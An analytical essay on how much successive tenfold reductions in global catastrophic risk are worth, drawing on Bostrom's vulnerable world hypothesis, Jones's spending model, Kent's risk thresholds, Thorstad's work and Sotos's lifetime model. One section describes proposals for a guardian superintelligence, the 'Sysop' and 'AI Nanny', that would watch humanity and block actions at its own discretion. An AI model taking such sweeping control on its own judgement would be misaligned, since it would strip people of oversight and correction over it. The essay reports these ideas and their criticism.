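# The Marginal Cost of the Last Tenfold Cuts in Catastrophe Risk

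## Residual risk and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Residual risk is disaster planners' term for the danger that remains after protective measures are in place. *Residual risk* (2017), an entry in the terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, states that societies must maintain emergency response and recovery capacities for this remaining danger. This is workable for floods and earthquakes, but less so for an event that would kill a large part of humanity, because the event itself might destroy much of the capacity to respond.

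Suppose that a government, a world body or a superintelligent AI has the job of making such catastrophes almost impossible. It has already dealt with the large, visible dangers, and the people it answers to now ask for one more tenfold cut in residual risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the measures already taken, expressed here as a chance per year. A tenfold cut reduces that chance to one tenth, for instance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The marginal cost of a cut is the extra cost of that cut alone, whether in money, liberty or new risks created by the protection itself.

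In an invented example, a catastrophe that would kill 15 per cent of 8 billion people, or 1.2 billion, has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. Of that 0.01, states account for 0.009, organized groups for 0.0009, small cells for 0.00009 and lone individuals for 0.00001. A protector that ended all the danger from states would make the first tenfold cut. To reach 1 in 100,000, it would also have to end the danger from groups and cells, leaving only the danger from lone individuals. Each cut is tenfold, but the first removes 0.009 per year and the third only 0.00009. An amount well worth spending on the first cut could therefore be too much to spend on the third.

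### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument that protection must eventually reach every individual. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

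Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

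In this "easy nukes" world, secrecy fails first. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and physicists in other countries would discover the method anyway. A government that banned nuclear physics would have to close university departments, and the expelled students would speculate about the reason until some of them guessed it. Confiscating the materials also largely fails, because people hide batteries, and broken glass stays scattered across the landscape for a long time. Nihilists, extortionists and people who are simply curious destroy many cities. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors live without electricity or glass, and the authorities enforce the bans with paid informers, police raids and continuous digital monitoring.

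This isolates the role of luck, because nobody decided that fissile material should be hard to make, but it isn't evidence about actual physics.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for the present world order, which has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly reject. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems where vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives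 vary widely. Most actors pursue money, status or comfort to a substantial degree, while a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly as a result.

The anarchy in the vulnerable world hypothesis is a matter of degree. Even well-run states don't prevent every murder, and they survive this because a murderer usually kills few people.

Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation below extinction, at an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. As a share of humanity, 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom chose this threshold because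 he wants a harm large enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and he thinks regional ruin on that scale is sufficient.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it.
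- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk and ruins its inventors by accident, as when an imagined physics experiment converts the planet into strange matter.

Type-1 vulnerabilities matter most for the last tenfold cuts because the danger comes from private individuals, who are not bound by treaties and may need only one attempt to cause a catastrophe. Surveillance of citizens does little to prevent a first strike, since the state doing the surveillance is itself the danger. Polluters can be held accountable afterwards, and a few who escape do little harm, but with a Type-1 technology, enforcement may have to come before the act and miss no one.

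A Type-1 vulnerability exists where moderate harm is extremely easy to cause, or where extreme harm is moderately easy to cause. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working together for a year. Most cities would probably survive if such a team could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but he expects civilization to fall within a few years if it could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

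### Why a few willing people are enough

This reasoning depends mostly on the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom's argument that it exists is close to the law of large numbers. Any randomly selected person has some small chance of wanting to commit mass destruction, whether out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity about what would happen, so a very large population will include some people who want to. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which means more than 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. This figure is a judgement for which he cites no survey or count of cases, and the paper gives readers no evidence for preferring it to one ten times higher or lower.

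The exact size of the residual may matter less than it seems to, however. Bostrom estimates that halving it would lower Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new technology would need one willing person, a hundred or ten thousand to bring down civilization, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. On that assumption, the chance that a residual of *R* people is large enough grows with the logarithm of *R*. The base-10 logarithm is about 3.9 for 8,000 people and about 3.6 for 4,000, which is 8 per cent lower. Cutting the risk tenfold this way would mean lowering the logarithm to 0.39, which corresponds to two or three people in the whole world. This calculation is crude, particularly for very small residuals, but it explains why Bostrom expects so little from persuasion, moral education or other ways of changing what people want. He thinks only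 a radical re-engineering of human nature would shrink the residual far enough.

He allows one exception. A dangerous technique may at first require special equipment and training, so for several years only the staff of certain laboratories could use it. Screening applicants for those jobs could then reduce the risk noticeably and allow time for other measures.

### The argument for watching everyone

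Joining the hypothesis to the idea of successive tenfold cuts gives an argument in four steps.

1. The cheapest and largest reductions come first.
2. What remains comes from rarer and more scattered actors.
3. Nobody can deter such actors or pick them out in advance.
4. Therefore only monitoring everyone, everywhere, reaches them.

Bostrom defends the claims about deterrence and monitoring. He never discusses tenfold cuts, and he offers only practical advice about the order of reductions. He suggests beginning with partial solutions and "low-hanging fruits", such as tracking key biological materials, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and requiring suppliers to verify their customers' identities. This advice is sensible, but it does not show that each later cut costs more.

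The numbers in the invented example guarantee that scattered individuals will make up the remaining risk, but the same claim about the real world needs evidence. A protector might be very effective against terrorists and then find that most of the remaining risk came from a rivalry between two superpowers, or from an experiment with a hidden flaw. Both dangers appear in Bostrom's typology, and surveillance of private citizens would do little about either.

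The argument is much stronger on deterrence. The threat of punishment works on people who mind being punished, but the residual consists by definition of people who would accept serious harm to themselves. Bostrom concludes that deterrence would be inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies even if the police caught every perpetrator. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a related argument about a future in which governments regulate AI only lightly. Mutual assured destruction would not apply in that future, so defenders would have to block each offensive technology separately, and some future weapons may be far easier to build than to stop.

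Identifying attackers beforehand is a separate problem from deterring them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who describes most individual bad actors as "disturbed individuals" whose behaviour is almost by definition unpredictable and irrational. He worries that AI could make it much easier for such people, including the unskilled, to kill on a large scale, and biology worries him most. If he is right about their unpredictability, a watch list based on motive will miss many of them. But attackers also need knowledge, materials and equipment, and a protector can look for those without knowing who is disturbed, as Bostrom's point about laboratory staff implies.

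Bostrom reaches the final step by elimination, arguing that none of the other countermeasures works as a general solution. Censorship fails because other people rediscover what the censor suppresses. Restricting materials fails if the ingredients, such as glass and metal, are already everywhere. One developer's caution does not constrain the next. That leaves preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. He thinks states would need ubiquitous surveillance to do this, and in his most intensive version everyone wears a camera and microphone around their neck. He also wants strong global governance, because a single country that declined to take part could harbour the attacker.

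This elimination is convincing for a technology that has every bad property at once: the recipe has spread, the ingredients are common, one person suffices and no defence exists. If any of these is missing, a cheaper measure may become useful again. Bostrom himself says that targeted controls give partial protection against a limited set of black balls, and that civilization needs surveillance for a *general* ability to cope with whatever the urn contains. A protector that wants one more tenfold cut in a risk it can already describe needs something narrower, and may be able to get it at lower cost. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise makes the modest claim that better surveillance could help to identify and stop actors such as bioterrorists. That claim leaves room for other means, whereas the fourth step requires surveillance to be the only one.

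Bostrom argues that waiting until a particular danger appears could leave too little time to respond. A laboratory may publish a result one week, and a blogger may explain the next week how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. The warning time might be hours or days, while a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build. This is a problem for any plan that depends on describing the risk first, and it is the best reason for wanting a general monitoring ability in advance.

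### How far the hypothesis goes

Bostrom argues only that there is a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, one that other considerations may outweigh, though newspaper summaries tend to present the paper as a call for mass surveillance. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He mentions the dangers of tyranny without trying to weigh them, and offers no overall verdict. The policing capacity he has in mind is the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and his argument supports wider policing only where that capacity requires it.

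It is hard to find evidence for or against the vulnerable world hypothesis. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own end near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. No ordinary experiment can decide between the two, because both concern all the technologies people might ever develop. Someone could show that a cheap means of annihilation exists by building one, but that would not show that its use was near-inevitable. Expert intuition is a poor substitute for experiment. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

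Nielsen also points out that an invention's destructiveness depends on its surroundings. Fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire-retardant materials, a fire brigade and building laws. Whether a pathogen starts a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it encounters. So the colour of a ball can depend on what has already come out of the urn, and a protector can sometimes change it by building defences. Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously enough to doubt whether open, aggressive pursuit of basic science should continue forever. But he is extremely hesitant about Bostrom's remedy and suspects that there are other solutions, though he does not say which he thinks most promising.

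### Guardian AI

Proposals to give the protector's role to a machine are older than Bostrom's paper. Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), described a "Sysop", a benevolent superintelligence that acts as the underlying operating system for the solar system and stays out of sight. People could do as they liked with the matter they controlled, but a command to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would fail. His reasoning anticipates the apocalyptic residual, since he argues that if many independent superintelligences arise, one of them will sooner or later be an aggressor. In a mailing-list post of March 2001 he added that a friendly superintelligence becomes a Sysop because it judges that the role best serves its friendly purpose, not because anyone programmed it to be one. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a more limited AI, somewhat above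 human intelligence, with connections to worldwide surveillance systems, control of a large force of robots, strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and a mandate to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. One of his premises is that individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and money. His Nanny would also help to abolish disease and scarcity, whereas a guardian AI in the strict sense would be a superintelligent system whose only task is to prevent catastrophes. Goertzel's case assumes that a Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that reliably brings about a good future. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* records Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that programming a safe one would first require solving most, if not all, of the problems of friendly AI, in which case it offers little of the shortcut that Goertzel wanted.

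## Choosing how low the remaining risk should be

An order to prevent catastrophes, whether given to a government or a guardian AI, doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Economists can derive a limit from what people pay to lower their own chance of dying, and a protector using that method might stop at a residual risk of roughly 1 in 1,500 per year. A limit consistent with the rules for radioactive waste would be near 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a million billion. Calculations based on the value of the long-term future sometimes give no stopping point.

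### What people pay for safety

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If each of a thousand people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. United States agencies use a figure of about that size when they write safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied it to the chance that AI kills everyone. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). That sum covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, so Jones spreads it over the time before the danger arrives. Counting only people alive today, he gets between 5 and 10 per cent of income annually over 10 to 20 years.

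This would be the right amount if money could remove the whole risk. Since it probably can't, Jones builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and mitigation for about ten years. At the end of that period a one-time risk *δ* either kills everybody or passes. The person should keep adding to mitigation until another dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected future life. Jones writes this condition as

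*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *L*

where *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and *L* is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, about 180 for an average American. If *η* is 0.01 and *δ* is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

To get more exact results he specifies how the risk responds to spending *x*:

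*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀ e^(−*αx*)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of it that spending can remove, and *α* measures how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, *δ*₀ is 1 per cent, *φ* is one half, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. This lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, far short of a tenfold cut.

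In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk falls to 8.3 per cent with a starting risk of 0.5 per cent, and to zero with a starting risk of 0.1 per cent. Solving his equation for the risk at which spending stops gives about 0.24 per cent over the decade. Below that, on his baseline figures, people gain more from consuming the money than from spending it to reduce the risk further.

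Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, such as a starting risk between 0 and 2 per cent and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. The best share of GDP averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, cites this average, "above 8 per cent", as Jones's result when future generations are given no weight.

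The value of a life is better grounded than the effect of spending, because nobody has measured how much existential risk a year's GDP would remove. Jones considers values from zero to 99 per cent of the removable risk. He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. This is evidence that a country can bear costs on this scale, though Jones concedes there is little sense that the amount was optimal.

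The same price per life gives a budget for each tenfold cut in the invented example. The catastrophe kills 15 per cent of people, so a cut from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 per year lowers each person's annual chance of death by 0.00135, which is worth $13,500. The next two cuts are worth $1,350 and $135. Ending the remaining danger from lone individuals would be worth $15 per person per year. Across 8 billion people that is $120 billion a year, and the true figure is lower, because most of the world is poorer than the United States and would pay less. On this method, for any measure that works only against lone individuals, the money spent plus the value of the liberty lost has to be less than that.

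### Consistency with risks people already accept

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that the physicist Arthur Compton would have refused to go ahead with the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not find any such calculation. The Los Alamos analysis gave physical reasons why it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but did not estimate its probability. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But because Compton never corrected Buck,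 Kent infers that Compton probably did regard three in a million as about the highest acceptable risk for a single event in the middle of a world war.

Kent's main subject is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared it might produce a "killer strangelet", a lump of strange matter that would fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the Earth. Bostrom's type-0 vulnerability is named after this scenario. Theory gave good reasons to think it impossible. Two groups of physicists also used astronomy to calculate upper bounds on the risk, since cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group put the chance of catastrophe during RHIC's ten-year run below 2 × 10⁻⁸, calling this "a safe and stringent upper bound".

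Kent multiplied that bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thinks RHIC clearly would not have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and guesses that most people would tolerate fewer than about ten deaths. By ordinary principles of risk aversion, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number, so the bound alone should not have reassured anyone. The other group's most cautious bound, 10⁻⁵, allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at CERN, called the multiplication "absurd".

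A bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it, and Kent stresses that the true risk may have been exactly zero. He judges a bound by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk equalled it. To keep the expected number of deaths below one, the chance of killing 6 billion people must be well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Kent gets a much lower ceiling from radiation policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing risks until the most exposed people faced less than a one in a million chance of serious harm per year. The accidents considered would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent takes five as representative, which gives a tolerated loss of 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year. Dividing that by 6 billion potential victims gives a ceiling of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per year, which he rounds to 10⁻¹⁵.

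Counting future generations lowers the ceiling further. Kent supposes that 10 billion people will be alive at any one time for the next billion years and that each will live for a century, which makes 10¹⁷ lives. That is 10 million times the number alive at once, so the ceiling drops to 10⁻²².

In the invented example, where the catastrophe kills 1.2 billion people, Kent's method without future lives gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per year. That is more than twelve tenfold cuts below the starting risk of 1 in 100, and probably no one could verify such a low figure.

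Almost all of this stringency comes from the decision to count how many people share the danger. Guidance from the UK government (2012) kept the level of one in a million per year for the risk to members of the public from buried waste. Britain's Health Protection Agency recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 for events affecting a disposal site, and applied it to a representative individual among the more exposed people and to a single site. Both are limits on one person's risk. A global catastrophe with a chance of 10⁻⁶ per year would expose each person to no more than that, and the further nine orders of magnitude come from counting everyone exposed. Counting them goes further than the regulators' wording, but it is surely right, because a billion deaths are worse than one even if every victim faced the same odds.

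The comparison with a waste site has a weakness that Kent's arithmetic doesn't address. A standard for permitting new hazards is a poor guide to how much anyone should sacrifice to reduce existing ones, because a regulator can refuse a new site and lose little, whereas a protector inherits most of its risk and must give up something to remove it.

Kent himself raises a similar objection, that his ceilings ignore benefits, and partly accepts it. The comparison with 120 certain deaths already allows for benefits, since people would reject those deaths even knowing what RHIC might discover. The 10⁻¹⁵ ceiling doesn't, and an experiment might have a greater chance than that of leading to a discovery that saves many lives. Others told him that such standards would bring ordinary life to a halt. He replies that before people abandon the standard, they should name the activities it would stop, and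 that physicists could have lowered the RHIC bounds considerably with more research. He also grants that people take risks for pleasure and might, as a species, prefer not to worry about tiny ones, though he sees no consensus on what should replace lives as the measure.

A further objection would give the protector a much easier target, based on the natural risk of extinction from asteroids. An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and allowing for the chance that some people survive, the extinction risk is 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year. Officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than 10⁻⁹. Kent finds this reasoning unpersuasive, though he admits that many thoughtful people accept it. He points out that everyone dies within about 120 years anyway, yet nobody would excuse an industry that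 killed 10,000 people a year on the ground that natural causes kill far more. People may also soon be able to deflect asteroids, which would lower the benchmark.

### The value of the long-term future

When Kent counts future lives, he treats the future as having a fixed value *V* that a catastrophe would destroy. If humanity faces a risk *r* once and keeps all of *V* when it survives, a tenfold cut lowers the expected loss from *rV* to 0.1*rV*, a gain of 0.9*rV*. Each further tenfold cut therefore gains a tenth as much as the one before. If *V* is 10¹⁷ lives, even a cut from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ saves 90 billion lives in expectation. A protector would keep cutting the risk for a very long time, but the gain shrinks with each cut and will eventually fall below the cost.

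The result is different for a danger that returns every year. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *r* every year and a catastrophe ends everything. The chance of surviving *i* years is (1 − *r*)^*i*. Adding these chances over all future years gives an expected survival of (1 − *r*)/*r*, or about 1/*r* years. A permanent tenfold cut lengthens that to about 10/*r*, a gain of 9/*r* years. This gain is inversely proportional to *r*, so each further tenfold cut adds about ten times as many years as the one before.

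| Tenfold cut | Gain if the risk comes once | Gain if the hazard is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² to 10⁻³ | 0.009 *V* | 900 years |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | 0.0009 *V* | 9,000 years |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.00009 *V* | 90,000 years |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.000009 *V* | 900,000 years |

A protector that relies on the constant-hazard formula has no reason to stop cutting risk. A one-time loss would have to grow more than tenfold at every step to keep up with the gains. A permanent loss also gives little reason to stop. If a tenfold cut in risk removes a share *c* of the value of every future year, the future lasts ten times as long at (1 − *c*) of its former yearly value, so its total value still rises whenever *c* is below 0.9. A world in which every life was worth only 11 per cent of what it is now would count as an improvement. The same reasoning would justify a similar sacrifice for the next cut, and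 almost any form of surveillance.

However, the formula holds only if civilization cannot recover from the catastrophe. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, from which people could recover. If each such event causes a loss of *D* and civilization then rebuilds, the expected loss is *rD* per year and a tenfold cut saves 0.9*rD* per year. That saving shrinks with each cut, as it does for a one-off risk. The catastrophe in the invented example therefore belongs in the constant-hazard column only if it also makes recovery impossible.

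The cut must also be permanent. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) uses a model in which each century is worth *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*. Reducing the risk by a fraction *f* in this century alone is worth *fv*, whatever *r* is, because the future after this century is worth about *v*/*r*. A higher risk therefore makes the reduction larger and the value of the future it protects smaller by the same factor. A tenfold cut for one century is worth 0.9*v*, whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or one in a million. If the reduction lasts through all future centuries, it is worth (*f*/(1 − *f*))(*v*/*r*). For a tenfold cut this is 9*v*/*r*, the same as in the constant-hazard formula.

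Thorstad doubts that anyone alive can lower the risk in very distant centuries, because that would require today's institutions to last, or leave successors, for millions of years. In his model, even removing all risk for *N* centuries adds only *N* centuries' worth of value, so Goertzel's AI Nanny, which would hand over power within 200 years, could add about two centuries' worth.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, restates the difficulty as a coordination problem between generations. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must be only about two in a million in every century. If people today run a 1 in 10 risk, roughly a hundred thousand later generations would have to run none to bring the average down to one in a million.

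Thorstad also shows how much the cost of saving a year of life depends on other dangers. In one of its models, an earlier study of biosecurity estimated that a $250 billion programme to lower biological extinction risk by 1 per cent would cost between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad calculates that if total extinction risk is 20 per cent per century, the cost in that model is between $7,100 and $20,000, because many of the people the programme saves from a pandemic, or their descendants, die of something else.

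Background risk limits the constant-hazard gains. Suppose a separate danger, which the protector cannot reduce, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilization each year. Expected survival is then about 1/(*r* + 0.0001) years, and the four cuts in the table add roughly 810, 4,090, 4,090 and 810 years. The gains rise until the risk the protector controls is about as large as the background risk, and then they fall. So it would be a mistake for a protector to keep tightening its watch on lone individuals while a larger terminal danger, such as war between great powers, remained unchanged.

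Discounting has the same mathematical effect as background risk. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the year before, the first three tenfold cuts gain the equivalent of about 7.3, 0.96 and 0.10 present years, so the protector would soon stop cutting. But the Australian Treasury lecture gives a good reason not to discount lives this way: at 5 per cent a year, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today.

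### Whether the hazard will fall by itself

Many people who consider extinction likely hold the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. This makes safety today much more valuable than it would be under a constant hazard. Thorstad considers a risk of 20 per cent per century that falls to 0.1 per cent after two centuries, and finds that reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries like the present one. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 of a century.

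The hypothesis also affects when to stop cutting risk. If the future becomes safe by itself once a temporary danger passes, surviving that danger secures a fixed amount of value, so the one-off formula applies and each successive cut is worth less. A protector who accepts the hypothesis would work extremely hard on the first few cuts, but could still reach a point where the next one was not worth the effort.

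Thorstad finds three arguments for the hypothesis unconvincing. One is the hope, shared by Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord, that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but neither explains in much detail how this would lower the risk by several orders of magnitude. Another is that settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural extinction risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total at 1 in 6, and a few colonies in the solar system would do little to protect against an engineered pathogen or a hostile AI.

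Thorstad takes an economic argument more seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2020 that as societies get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will eventually spend enough on safety to drive risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks come from technology, and that it describes the best possible allocation of resources, which real governments may not choose. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that where dangerous technology already exists, further development can lower the risk by bringing protective inventions sooner and by making a planner willing to pay more for safety. The growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive. This answers much of the objection about technology, but governments may not spend what the planner would,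 so the second objection remains.

Thorstad mentions only in a footnote the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period. Some readers of Riley Harris's summary of his work objected that most people who accept the hypothesis do so mainly for this reason. One reader defended the omission, arguing that the idea of a godlike aligned AI is popular in a few subcultures but unproven. The omission matters here because a guardian AI might keep risk near zero for a very long time.

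*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds on this possibility. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is attainable, and only a 10 per cent chance that humanity would reach it after escaping the present danger. The value of preventing extinction then falls by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the future might hold 10⁵² lives. This arithmetic is correct, but the post also argues that any non-zero chance of infinitely many happy lives makes the expected value infinite. As one commenter observed, the same chance of infinite value remains if the protector does something else. Every option then has infinite expected value, so the calculation can't rank them or help set a target.

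*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) separates "state risk", which builds up for as long as the world remains at a given level of capability, from "step risk", which comes with each advance to a new level. The first run of a new collider is closest to a step risk, so the one-off formula suits it. Lone actors are mostly a state risk, because once a recipe for a deadly pathogen has spread, somebody may use it this year or in fifty years. But a state risk need not stay constant. If vaccines and detectors would make the pathogen harmless after thirty years, a small yearly chance *r* adds up to a total risk of about 30*r*, and each tenfold cut in *r* is again worth a tenth of the one before.

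## Working out which threats remain after each tenfold cut

A protector that has set a target still has to find out who could cause a catastrophe after each cut. It can do this by splitting the risk by source. For each kind of actor, it multiplies their number *N* by the chance *p* that any one of them triggers a catastrophe in a given year, and then adds the products:

residual risk ≈ *N*₁*p*₁ + *N*₂*p*₂ + *N*₃*p*₃ + …

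Strictly, this sum is the expected number of catastrophes per year, which is slightly higher than the chance of at least one. At 1 in 100, the difference is negligible.

So far the invented example has included only the products. This table adds numbers of actors and individual chances, also invented, that reproduce those products. The last column gives the residual risk if the protector ends all danger from the source in that row and every source above it.

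| Source | Number of actors | Yearly chance for each | Risk per year | Residual risk after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 10⁻³ |
| Organized groups | 90 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0009 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Small cells | 900 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00009 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Lone individuals | 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.00001 | 0 |

In the table, getting the risk below 10⁻⁵ requires reducing the danger from lone individuals, but real measures rarely remove a danger completely. If treaties and safer command systems removed 99 per cent of the danger from states, the remaining 1 per cent would still be 0.00009 per year, nine times the danger from all lone individuals. The danger from states has to fall 900-fold to match the danger from individuals. So even in an example designed to leave individuals until last, a protector looking for its fourth cut might do better to reduce the danger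 from states further.

Individuals come last because each actor's chance falls faster than the number of actors rises. At each step down the table, there are about ten times as many actors, but each one's chance is a hundred times smaller. If the chances fell more slowly than the numbers rose, individuals would be the largest source.

### When destruction is easy

Suppose somebody publishes an easy recipe for mass destruction that gives every actor an extra 1 in 100,000 chance per year of triggering the catastrophe. The danger from states barely changes, from 0.009 to 0.00909, but the 10,000 lone individuals now contribute 0.1, and the total rises to about 0.12. Ending all the danger from states, groups and cells would lower the total only to 0.10, so the first tenfold cut, to 0.012, is impossible without reducing the danger from individuals.

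This is Bostrom's "easy nukes" world, and it doesn't fit the earlier four-step argument for watching everyone. In that argument, scattered actors are the threat that remains after the easier reductions, but in this world they are the main problem from the start. Even a protector with modest ambitions would have to deal with them.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models how the ranking changes for biological attacks. In the model, an attacker has to complete several independent steps. An actor's chance of completing each step rises with their power along an S-shaped curve, and power is distributed by a power law, so weak actors greatly outnumber strong ones. If an attack happened, it would probably come from a powerful actor. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

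An invented example shows why. Suppose a strong actor has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step and a weak actor 30 per cent, and there are 100 weak actors for every strong one. With six steps, a strong actor is 3⁶, or 729, times as likely to finish, so the odds are about 7 to 1 that a successful attacker is strong. With two steps, a strong actor is only nine times as likely, so the odds are about 11 to 1 that a successful attacker is weak. The number of actors and their motives are the same in both cases.

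When the steps differ in difficulty, who can finish depends largely on the hardest one. Making the easy steps easier may therefore change little, but a technology that removes the hardest step could suddenly change the ranking of threats.

### Sotos's model of civilization's lifetime

Sotos (2018), a physician, worked out what happens when many people can each end civilization. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* is partly an attempt to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. Its survival formula is

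*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

where *E* is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilization, *P* is the chance per year that any one of them does it, and *C*(*y*) is the chance that civilization survives for *y* years. The actors are independent, *E* and *P* stay constant, and the first attack ends everything. Setting *C* to one half and solving for *y* gives a median lifetime of about 0.7/(*EP*) years.

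The product *EP* is the residual risk per year from these actors. At a residual risk of 10⁻⁵, the median time until civilization collapses is about 70,000 years. A protector may care more about earlier dates, such as when the chance of collapse reaches 5 per cent, which takes about a thirteenth of the median time.

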